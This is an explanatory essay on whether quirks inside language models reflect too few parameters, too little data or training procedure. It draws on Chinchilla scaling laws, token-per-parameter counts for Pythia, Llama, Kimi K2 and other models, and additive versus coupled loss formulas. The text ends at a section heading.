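# Undertrained language models and the limits of capacity explanations

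## What it means for a model to lack parameters, data or training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers encode. They often find something untidy, such as one neuron that responds to a dozen unrelated phrases, and they often explain it by saying that the network has too few parameters or dimensions for all that it must learn. This is a capacity explanation, where capacity means what a network of a given size could represent or store if training were ideal.

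Blaming a network's errors on too few parameters makes sense when the network has learned all it can. Many networks stop short of that point because their developers run out of computing budget or text while more training would still help.

A language model receives the phrase "social security" as two tokens, though the pair means something that neither word means alone. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that detect such pairs in Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on a text collection called the Pile. To locate them, they fitted simple classifiers that could each use only a handful of neurons. They found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security" and mostly stay inactive when only one of the two words appears. All three also respond to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly,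 and only their sum separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Gurnee and colleagues explain this by limited capacity, arguing that a network with more features to represent than neurons has to let the features overlap, an arrangement known as superposition.

Overlap also occurs in models that stopped training very early for their size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured it among the output vectors, one per vocabulary token, of several model families, including OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) reports that OPT models trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than five tokens per parameter for the 66-billion version. More text would very likely have improved that model. Its vectors may overlap because the network has no room to separate them, because it wasn't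 trained long enough to do so, or because of something in the way it was learning.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.72 corresponds to a typical probability of about 18 per cent. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Researchers track the loss on both the training text and held-back test text. An epoch is one full pass over the training text.

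The compute needed for training, C, can be estimated from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this estimate with a component-by-component count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within 10 per cent.

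A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the lowest loss for that budget.

### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one analysis, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and plotted final loss against size. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained on too few tokens. A third analysis fitted a formula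 to all the final losses. The three analyses gave closely matching results. As the budget grows, parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter (20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters, about 1.5 trillion for one of 67 billion).

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, which was far too few for their size by Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates. For Gopher's compute budget, they estimated that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent, and 65.1 per cent on the BIG-bench tasks, against Gopher's 54.4 per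 cent.

Chinchilla also had a better optimiser than Gopher (the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes) and kept a more precise copy of its weights during training. In a side test with a 680-million-parameter model, Chinchilla's settings clearly outperformed Gopher's, so some of the gain at 70 billion parameters probably did not come from the token count. A smaller comparison better isolates the effect of how compute is split between parameters and training tokens. At a budget of 10²¹ operations, a model with 2.80 billion parameters ended with a lower loss than one with 4.74 billion, which is close to the size that an earlier rule recommended.

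The earlier rule came from Kaplan and colleagues, who advised in 2020 that most new compute should go into model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the optimiser's steps, which developers lower towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for every run and estimated the results of shorter training from losses partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been in runs planned to be that short. This flaw in the training procedure helped bias the result towards larger models.

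### Two meanings of "undertrained"

Hoffmann and colleagues called the models of 2022 "significantly undertrained", meaning that their ratio of training data to parameters was below the compute-optimal level. In a plainer sense, a model is undertrained if more training at the same size would still improve it materially. A model can be undertrained in one sense but not the other, and only the plainer sense bears directly on whether a network has reached its capacity. Below, "undertrained" has only the plainer sense.

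Researchers use these terms loosely. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on about 1.5 tokens per parameter. It grants that this ratio is not compute-optimal but calls the models "sufficiently trained" because their loss curves were stable over the last 3,000 steps. That may be enough for comparing models of the same kind, which was the paper's purpose, but it is weak evidence that the models had learned what they could. A loss curve also flattens when the learning rate is so low that each step barely changes the weights, and such a model might have kept improving for a long time with more text and a new learning-rate schedule.

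A compute-optimal model is itself undertrained, and by design. Suppose a developer has found the best split for some budget. Now make the model one per cent smaller and give it one per cent more tokens, so that the cost stays the same. If this lowered the loss, the original split was not the best one after all. The same goes for a shift in the other direction. At the optimum the two effects must therefore cancel:

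N · ∂L/∂N = D · ∂L/∂D

For a compute-optimal model, one per cent more tokens would lower the loss L by as much as one per cent more parameters. Both gains are above zero, since the loss kept falling as compute budgets grew throughout the experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues make this point in passing when they agree with Kaplan and colleagues that compute-optimal models should not be trained to their lowest possible loss. As far as the loss is concerned, then, an interpretability researcher who attributes an oddity in a compute-optimal model to a lack of parameters could equally attribute it to a lack of data.

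Open models give a rough idea of how much compute-optimal models could still improve with more training. Dey and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained the Cerebras-GPT models on the Pile at 20 tokens per parameter and compared them with the Pythia models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens from the same collection.

| Parameters (Cerebras-GPT / Pythia) | Cerebras-GPT: tokens | Cerebras-GPT: loss | Pythia: tokens | Pythia: loss |
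|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 / 2.8 billion | 53 billion | 1.834 | 300 billion | 1.720 |
| 6.7 / 6.9 billion | 133 billion | 1.704 | 300 billion | 1.626 |
| 13 / 12 billion | 257 billion | 1.572 | 300 billion | 1.582 |

The losses are measured on the Pile's test text. The pairs are not controlled, since the model families differ in architecture and training settings. But Pythia's advantage shrinks as the token counts get closer, and it disappears in the last row, where they are nearly equal. We would expect this if the extra tokens accounted for most of the advantage. The 2.7-billion-parameter model was compute-optimal, but more training could still have lowered its loss considerably. Most openly documented models are now trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter. They are usually called "overtrained", which does not mean overfitted.

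### One pass over the text

Long training mostly does not cause overfitting, in which a network fits its training text more closely but does worse on new text, as long as the training text is fresh. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) reported no overfitting in one-epoch training, and found that regularisation, the techniques meant to prevent it, only slowed training. The paper predicted that researchers would turn their attention to model capacity, since overfitting would no longer hide its effects.

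*Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) gives a statistical reason why language models don't overfit on their first pass through the training data. A batch of text that the network hasn't been trained on is an independent sample from the same source as the test text. The loss on that batch is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, so training on it with small enough steps is, in effect, training on the test loss. On a second pass, the weights already depend on the batch, so the loss on it tends to underestimate the test loss. Worse, the lowest possible training loss requires the network to put all its probability on whatever happened to come next in the training text.

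*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports the effects of training models of several sizes on small datasets for up to 1,000 epochs. The models learn by restoring masked-out tokens. When the dataset was small enough and the model large enough, test loss eventually rose. It rose sooner in larger models and later with more distinct text. If too few parameters had caused the rise, adding parameters would have delayed it.

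The distinction between the amount of data and the amount of training is slightly blurred in practice, because training runs can repeat some text. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 1.24 passes over its main web collection. The Pile contains duplicate documents, so even a nominal single pass repeats some of them.

A model that sees each document only once still sees some facts and patterns many times, so whether it is short of data depends on the pattern. The capital of France appears on thousands of pages, a rule of grammar on nearly every page, and a minor official's date of birth perhaps on one. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies fall roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so the thousandth most common token appears about a thousandth as often as the most common. If facts and phrases vary in frequency even roughly as much, a model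 can have learned English punctuation about as well as it ever will and still be badly undertrained on rare facts.

*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports results on a grammar test of where reflexive pronouns such as "himself" may appear. Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6 per cent. A model with 124 million parameters, trained on only 100 million tokens, scored 78.9 per cent when its training text included a small, targeted change. This is a single test, and one on which the small model did especially well. Still, if 124 million parameters are enough for the rule, Llama's failure can hardly come from having too few. Llama also had plenty of text, so it more likely lacked sentences that make the rule plain.

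### Telling the explanations apart

Any structure inside a model can be explained in three ways. A capacity explanation attributes it to too few parameters or dimensions, a data explanation to too few examples of the right sort, and an optimisation explanation to the training procedure (the schedule, optimiser, regularisation and starting weights). A researcher can change each of these factors while holding the rest fixed.

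| Change | If capacity is the cause | If data is the cause | If optimisation is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same tokens | Structure weakens | Little change | Little change |
| More fresh tokens, same size | Structure persists and often strengthens | Structure weakens | Little change |
| Another schedule or optimiser, same size and tokens | Little change | Little change | Structure changes |

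The same test works for the loss. A model is parameter-limited, data-limited or optimisation-limited according to which change would help it most.

Showing that a model is undertrained does not rule out a capacity explanation, because the explanation often predicts that the structure will grow with further training. More text gives the network more to store while its size stays the same, so the packing should get tighter. A lightly trained network may have room to spare and fill up only later. If features move apart as training continues, a shortage of room probably did not push them together. If they crowd further, that supports the capacity explanation but does not prove it. Some overlap requires no learning, because when a network starts with more random vectors than dimensions, those vectors overlap before the first training step.

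The changes in the table are harder to separate in practice. Adding parameters gives the network more room, but larger networks also tend to learn more from each token, which can ease a shortage of data. They may also use the added room for other features. Pythia's smallest model has about 12,000 neurons of the kind that Gurnee and colleagues studied, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 524,000, yet compound words such as "social security" were spread over neurons in much the same way at every size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even small models learn the common phrases, and that larger ones also learn more of the rare features. If so, neurons could remain crowded however large the network became, and the similar spread across sizes would not rule out a capacity explanation.

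Tests of the effect of adding tokens can also mislead if they treat a checkpoint from the middle of a long run as a finished short run, as Kaplan and colleagues did. The checkpoint's learning rate is still high. Hoffmann and colleagues found that planning a schedule for over 25 per cent more steps than the run takes noticeably harms the final loss. Comparing optimisers partway through training can mislead in the same way. In their tests, a model trained with AdamW, Chinchilla's optimiser, overtook one trained with the older Adam only about 80 per cent of the way through, so a comparison at the halfway mark would have favoured Adam.

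Changes to the training procedure may move the loss only slightly. Dey and colleagues changed how starting weights and learning rates were set layer by layer, which lowered the loss by about 0.4 per cent, or 0.007 at a loss of 1.83. The drop associated with the extra tokens in the Pythia comparison is some sixteen times as large. A network's internal structure can be far more sensitive to such changes. Liu and colleagues trained a toy network to pass 1,000 features through 10 to 100 dimensions, with fresh data at every step, until it stopped improving. The result depended on weight decay, an optimiser setting that pulls weights towards zero. Under strong decay the network kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. Under weak or reversed decay it kept nearly all of them, but they overlapped. The shortage of dimensions meant that the network had to lose either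 the rare features or the separation between features, and weight decay determined which.

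## How many tokens per parameter models are trained on

Undertraining can explain an oddity inside a model only if training ended well before the model had learned what its size allowed. A first check is the number of training tokens per parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind trained Gopher on 1.1 and Chinchilla on 20. MT-NLG had the lowest ratio among the large models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed for comparison, with 270 billion training tokens for 530 billion parameters, or about half a token per parameter.

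These models were typically trained at or below the compute-optimal ratio, but developers have since gone far above it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 2 7B at about 290 tokens per parameter, Gemma 7B at 857 and Gemma 2 9B at 889. (The paper mislabels these figures as multiples of the recommended ratio. For Llama 2 7B, that multiple is about 14.) The software company Druva puts Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900, which is consistent with training on 15 trillion tokens. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in openly released models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had reached about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or some 400 tokens per parameter.

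### A count of 257 models

Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked 257 base models (models before any fine-tuning) against their developers' reports. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, called the active parameters.

| Type and size of model | Median tokens per parameter |
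|---|---|
| Dense, under 1 billion parameters | about 6,800 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

These figures include repeated text. But even if the median model with between 1 and 10 billion parameters had been trained on its text four times over, it would still have been trained on 260 tokens of unique text per parameter.

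The ratio of tokens to parameters falls with model size largely because developers tend to train several models on the same large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes dense models of 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters that were all trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, giving ratios of about 5,900, 3,100 and 690. Very large dense models can have ratios near the compute-optimal one. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (2024), for example, had 26 tokens per parameter in Epoch AI's table.

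The count leaves out every model whose developer hasn't published both its parameter count and its number of training tokens. Grok-1, for example, has 314 billion parameters, but the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of flagship open models, lists its token count as undisclosed. Developers of closed models usually publish neither number, so the medians mostly describe open models. Druva also claims that frontier models now routinely exceed a thousand tokens per parameter. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it for closed models.

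### Why developers overtrain

A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it. For a model with N parameters, training takes about 6N operations per token, and generation takes about 2N because it needs only a forward pass. Once a model has generated three times as many tokens as it saw in training, running it has used about as much compute as training it.

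Training Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of compute could have trained a model of about 26 billion parameters on 530 billion tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, the larger model would have had a lower loss, but it would have needed nearly four times as much compute to generate each token. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has good reason to choose the smaller model.

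Repeated sampling, in which a system attempts a question several times, makes small models even more attractive. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts on the same budget for running it. Roberts and colleagues included this trade-off when choosing the numbers of parameters and training tokens. They fitted two formulas to 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 that they had overtrained themselves. Both formulas favoured much smaller models, trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

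Roberts and colleagues also compared the trained models directly, with equal compute for training and equal compute for inference. One of the eight tasks was LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. The best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter, estimated from C ≈ 6ND. The inference budget allowed it 27 attempts, and it solved 49.9 per cent of the items. The compute-optimal model had 455 million parameters, which allowed about two attempts, and it solved 27.3 per cent. Overtrained models also did better on the other seven tasks, and they still did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

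These models were all small, and some of the wins were tiny. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.14 and 0.07 per cent before fine-tuning. The scoring also counts an item as solved if any attempt is right, so in practice there must be a way to recognise the right answer. The result doesn't change which split of the training budget gives the lowest loss, and by that standard an overtrained model is still too small for its training budget. Because its developer kept it small on purpose, a shortage of parameters is a more plausible explanation for what researchers find inside it.

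### The optimal ratio also moves

The figure of 20 depends on the text and the training recipe. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) cites earlier findings that the compute-optimal split varies with the source of the text. In the paper's own experiments, which covered more than 500 models, models trained on web documents that resembled benchmark questions needed 4.7 times less compute than models trained on unfiltered documents to reach the same benchmark accuracy.

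How researchers count parameters seems to matter less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the original Chinchilla results with three different parameter counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. All three fits used the same training runs, so they don't show how the ratio would change with different text.

Loss changes little near the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Dey and colleagues trained models of 111, 256 and 590 million parameters on the Pile at various ratios. Losses were lowest between 20 and 30 tokens per parameter but hardly changed between 20 and 40. Most differences were within the roughly 0.35 per cent variation between repeated runs, so a difference between 20 and 30 tokens per parameter means little.

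Two models with the same ratio may also have learned different amounts. *Kimi K2* (2025) cites earlier experiments by the Kimi Team in which the optimiser Muon substantially outperformed AdamW at the same model size and amount of text. Tokens per parameter measures how much text a model received relative to its size, but a better optimiser can help the model learn more from the same text.

### Mixture-of-experts models have two ratios

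A mixture-of-experts model replaces parts of its layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in such a layer and picks 8, plus one that every token passes through. It has 1.04 trillion parameters in total, of which 32.6 billion are active for any one token. The Kimi Team trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

15.5 trillion ÷ 1.04 trillion ≈ 15 tokens per total parameter

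15.5 trillion ÷ 32.6 billion ≈ 475 tokens per active parameter

Kimi K2 falls a little short of the classical ratio by the first figure and is at about 24 times that ratio by the second. Other models show similar gaps between the two figures. The figures for A.X K2 come from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and those for DBRX from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*.

| Model | Training tokens | Per total parameter | Per active parameter |
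|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 12 | 250 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 475 |
| DBRX | 12 trillion | 91 | 330 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 22 trillion | 610 | about 5,000 |

Active parameters are the natural choice for estimating compute, because a token requires no computation in the experts it skips. But they leave out too much to explain capacity. A network can store a fact in an expert that most tokens never reach, and inactive parameters do improve performance. The mixture-of-experts model in the last row matched the dense 32-billion-parameter model from *K2-Horizon*, or came within a few points of it, on every benchmark. Both models were trained on the same text, and the dense model used seven times as many parameters per token.

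The Kimi Team tested the effect of inactive parameters more directly. They added experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed, and the loss fell consistently. A model with 8 experts for every active one needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach a loss of 1.5 as a model with 48 for every active one. The extra parameters helped, but having six times as many experts reduced the compute needed by much less than a factor of six.

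Different parts of such a model also receive different amounts of training. If Kimi K2 spreads its tokens evenly across its 384 experts, each expert processes one token in 48, or about 320 billion of the 15.5 trillion, while the attention layers process all of them. An expert could therefore be trained on too little data even if the attention layers are trained on plenty. You can't tell from either ratio whether features must share directions in the hidden state, because adding experts doesn't widen the hidden state, which has 7,168 dimensions in Kimi K2.

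### Where the Pythia models fall

Many interpretability studies use Pythia because EleutherAI released its training text and 154 checkpoints of each model. *Pythia* (2023) reports that all eight sizes were trained on the same 299.9 billion tokens in the same order, so their tokens per parameter range from near the compute-optimal figure to far above it. The table also gives the ratio without embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors and back.

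| Pythia model | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per non-embedding parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 4,300 | 15,900 |
| 160 million | 1,900 | 3,500 |
| 410 million | 730 | 990 |
| 1 billion | 300 | 370 |
| 1.4 billion | 210 | 250 |
| 2.8 billion | 110 | 120 |
| 6.9 billion | 43 | 47 |
| 12 billion | 25 | 26 |

The two columns differ most for the smallest model, where embeddings make up nearly three quarters of the parameters. EleutherAI gave the models separate input and output embeddings, partly because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier. EleutherAI also trained a second set of models on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. That version has only 207 billion tokens, so training passed through it about one and a half times, with no sign of harm to the models' test scores.

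Pythia suits one of the tests that separate the three explanations, since a researcher can add parameters while keeping the training text fixed. But the ratio of tokens to parameters falls from 4,300 in the 70-million-parameter model to 43 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, so the models are not equally close to their limits. Features might overlap in the smallest model because it has run out of capacity, and in the 12-billion-parameter model because training ended too soon. The similar spread of compound words that Gurnee and colleagues found in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters may therefore have different causes at different sizes.

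Models can also keep changing after they pass the compute-optimal ratio. EleutherAI's researchers tracked whether models did better on tasks whose terms were common in the training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, this link appeared only after 65,000 steps, 45 per cent of the way through training. By then, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had been trained on about 49 tokens per parameter.

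### Which models may be undertrained

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary Transformers, the standard design for language models, at a range of ratios of tokens to parameters. In their model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, going from 12.5 to 25 fresh tokens per parameter lowered the loss by 0.093, while going from 200 to 400 lowered it by 0.034. A model with 2.4 times as many non-embedding parameters reached a loss 0.11 below the small model's final loss, after training on only 21 billion tokens compared with the small model's 34 billion. At 400 tokens per parameter, the small model could still improve with more text, but its size limited it much more.

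Undertraining is therefore a weak objection to capacity explanations for the small Pythia models and most recent small dense models, but a much stronger one for GPT-3, Gopher, the largest OPT models and briefly trained experimental models. For the Cerebras-GPT models and the largest Pythia models, which were trained near the compute-optimal ratio, a shortage of data is about as plausible as a shortage of parameters. Dense models trained on around 200 tokens per parameter, such as Llama 3 70B, are probably limited more by parameters than by data, though Huang and colleagues' largest model had only 778 million parameters.

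A model trained on a very high ratio of tokens to parameters can still be undertrained on rare facts, because most of the extra tokens are about something else. The Kimi Team thought one pass over knowledge-heavy text was not enough for a model to absorb it fully, so they had another language model rephrase such text so that Kimi K2 would be trained on the same facts more than once.

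## Splitting the loss into a parameter term and a data term

The number of tokens per parameter suggests which resource a model is short of, but it doesn't measure either shortage. A scaling law seems to do so. This is a formula, fitted to the final losses of many training runs, that predicts the loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this one in the third of their analyses:

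L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fit supplies the constants E, A, B, α and β. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. A/N^α is the parameter term, which shrinks as the model grows, and B/D^β is the data term, which shrinks as training gets longer. Their sum is the avoidable loss. The exponents set how fast each term shrinks. If α is 0.35, doubling the parameters removes a little over a fifth of the parameter term.

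Anyone with the constants can calculate both terms for a model and take the larger one as a sign of what the model lacks. If the parameter term is larger, a capacity explanation for what researchers find inside the model looks more plausible. Hoffmann and colleagues encourage this reading by interpreting the parameter term as the amount by which even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of an ideal predictor. They attribute the data term both to the limited number of training steps and to training on only a sample of the possible text. In one-epoch training, more steps usually mean more text, so we can't use the data term to tell a data explanation from an optimisation explanation.

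### Why a compute-optimal model is short of both

At the compute-optimal split, one per cent more parameters lowers the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. Each effect is easy to write down here, because N appears only in the parameter term and D only in the data term:

N · ∂L/∂N = −αA/N^α

D · ∂L/∂D = −βB/D^β

Setting the two equal gives the condition for the optimum:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In a compute-optimal model, the parameter term is β/α times the data term, whatever the compute budget. If the exponents are nearly equal, so are the two terms. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law in *Chinchilla Scaling* and found α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which makes the parameter term about 5 per cent larger than the data term.

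Near-equal exponents also explain why one ratio of tokens to parameters works across many compute budgets. Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives a best ratio proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). With the refitted exponents, a budget a thousand times larger lowers the best ratio by only 16 per cent.

### GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B

The table gives both terms for three models, first with the refitted constants and then with the original ones. For Llama 3 8B it assumes 15 trillion training tokens.

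| Model | Parameter term (refitted) | Data term (refitted) | Parameter term (original) | Data term (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.221 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.142 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.173 | 0.032 | 0.178 | 0.072 |

With the refitted constants, the estimates for the three models match what their token counts would suggest. Doubling GPT-3's training tokens would lower its loss by about 0.030, while doubling its parameters would lower it by 0.013. For Chinchilla, either change would lower the loss by about 0.017. For Llama 3 8B, doubling the tokens would lower the loss by 0.007, and doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.037.

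With the original constants, however, Chinchilla's data term is 1.7 times its parameter term, so the model seems to lack mainly data. Besiroglu and colleagues found that these constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' other two analyses supported 20.

The discrepancy arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over their runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting algorithm stopped before it reached the best constants. The team confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published a first version of their paper. Rounding made the discrepancy worse. The Hoffmann paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849, and using the rounded value inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. With the constants as printed, Chinchilla's parameter term is 0.083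 and its data term is 0.163.

### How far to trust the constants

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original losses, so they recovered 245 runs from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. They read model size and compute from the position of each point and the loss from its colour, to within about 0.01. They left the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, out of their main fit because the losses were far higher than the formula could match. Including them raised β from 0.37 to 0.45 and B from 2,085 to 12,530 (standard error 61,650). The formula fits worst where data is scarcest relative to model size, and those runs should be among the most informative about the data term.

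The parameter term depends on what researchers count as a parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* tests the effect of adding the same number to every model's parameter count, or subtracting it, which resembles the difference between counting embeddings and leaving them out. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters in either direction moved α from 0.20 to 0.48, while the constants in the data term showed no clear trend. The paper compares this with Pearce and Song's finding that including embeddings raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. Most of the effect comes from small models, because 40 million parameters is nearly all of the smallest model but a negligible share of the largest.

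All three worked examples also lie outside the range of the experiment. GPT-3 has about ten times as many parameters as the largest model in it, and Llama 3 8B was trained on about 30 times as many tokens as the longest run. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows how unreliable such extrapolation can be. It fits the same five-constant law to four published sets of runs, including the one recovered from the Chinchilla chart, and then searches for other constants that match the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training budget, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

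Part of that spread came from poor fitting, because the standard method had missed the best possible fit by between 2 and 180 per cent. But better fitting doesn't always remove the spread. On an artificial set of runs, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. The three models in the table require less extreme extrapolation, but the contrast between GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B is still much more reliable than the second decimal place of any term.

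### When the two shortages interact

Because the formula adds its terms, extra tokens should lower the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Huang and colleagues published losses that we can use to check this directly. Two of their ordinary Transformers, with 27 million and 206 million non-embedding parameters, had runs at nearly the same token counts, and every run used only fresh text.

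| Non-embedding parameters | Loss at 2.6–2.7 billion tokens | Loss at 10.3–10.9 billion tokens | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 million | 2.743 | 2.651 | 0.092 |
| 206 million | 2.469 | 2.328 | 0.141 |

Quadrupling the number of tokens helped the larger model about one and a half times as much. The difference is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.0014 where Huang and colleagues measured it.

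Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, looked for the same effect in a grid of 404 runs. They estimated ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the benefit of extra parameters changes as the number of tokens grows. In any law that adds a parameter term to a data term, this quantity is exactly zero. In the runs it was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, so increasing parameters and tokens together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a further power:

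L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, the new law is the same as the earlier one. On Videau and colleagues' two main sets of runs, the best k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new law cut the average error by more than half when predicting the loss of models that were larger or trained longer than those in the fit. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, k was about 0.77 and the two laws were about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in text and in how researchers tuned the training partly explain why the interaction is stronger in some sets of runs.

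Huang and colleagues use an equivalent formula. If X is the parameter term A/N^α and Y is the data term B/D^β, then

L = E + (X^q + Y^q)^(1/q)

Their fit gave q = 3.748 (Videau and colleagues write 1/q as k). Adding the terms directly, with q = 1, left an error about three times as large. A high q makes the larger term dominate. At the fitted value, if X is 1.5 times Y, then X^q is about 4.6 times Y^q, so reducing Y does little to lower the loss.

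The parameter weight measures this dominance:

w = X^q / (X^q + Y^q)

Cutting the parameter term by one per cent lowers the avoidable loss by about w per cent, and the same cut to the data term lowers it by about (1 − w) per cent. The next table applies the fitted constants to the 206-million-parameter model, which Huang and colleagues call the 271M model because they count embeddings. The model's parameter term is 1.62 throughout the table.

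| Tokens per non-embedding parameter | Data term Y | Parameter weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 1.66 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| 350 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the model's largest supply of fresh text was 350 tokens per parameter.

Videau and colleagues show that the outer power does not change the condition for compute-optimal training, which is αX^q = βY^q in Huang and colleagues' notation. This gives w = β/(α+β), or 0.53 with their exponents of 0.112 and 0.126. The 206-million model reaches that weight at 20 tokens per parameter. The optimum is thus again the Chinchilla ratio, despite a different text collection, a newer optimiser and a different formula, and the model is again short of both parameters and data. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, by contrast, one per cent more parameters would help about six times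 as much as one per cent more tokens.

Dividing the loss between the two shortages is much harder. At 20 tokens per parameter, the coupled law gives the 206-million-parameter model an avoidable loss of 1.92. Unlimited text alone would lower this by 0.30, and unlimited parameters alone by 0.35. The other 1.27 would disappear only if the model had more of both. In the additive law, the two reductions account for all the avoidable loss, so a split seems natural there.

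The runs also don't determine the loss floor, E, because none of them went on long enough for the loss to level off. Huang and colleagues' fit put E at 0.5, the lowest value they allowed, and removing that limit lowered it to between 0 and 0.3 without making the fit less accurate. On one of Videau and colleagues' sets of runs, E was 1.75 under the additive law and 1.14 under the coupled one. When E is lower, the other terms account for more of the loss.

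The choice of formula can reverse the diagnosis. For a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the additive law fitted to Videau and colleagues' 404-run grid gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter. The coupled law, and estimates that assume no formula, give 20 to 40. A model trained with that budget on 100 tokens per parameter would therefore be short of data under the additive law but short of parameters under the other estimates. However, the budget is ten times beyond the range of the data, and the coupled law's best ratio falls as compute grows in this grid but rises in the researchers' other grid.

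### Runs that cannot separate the terms

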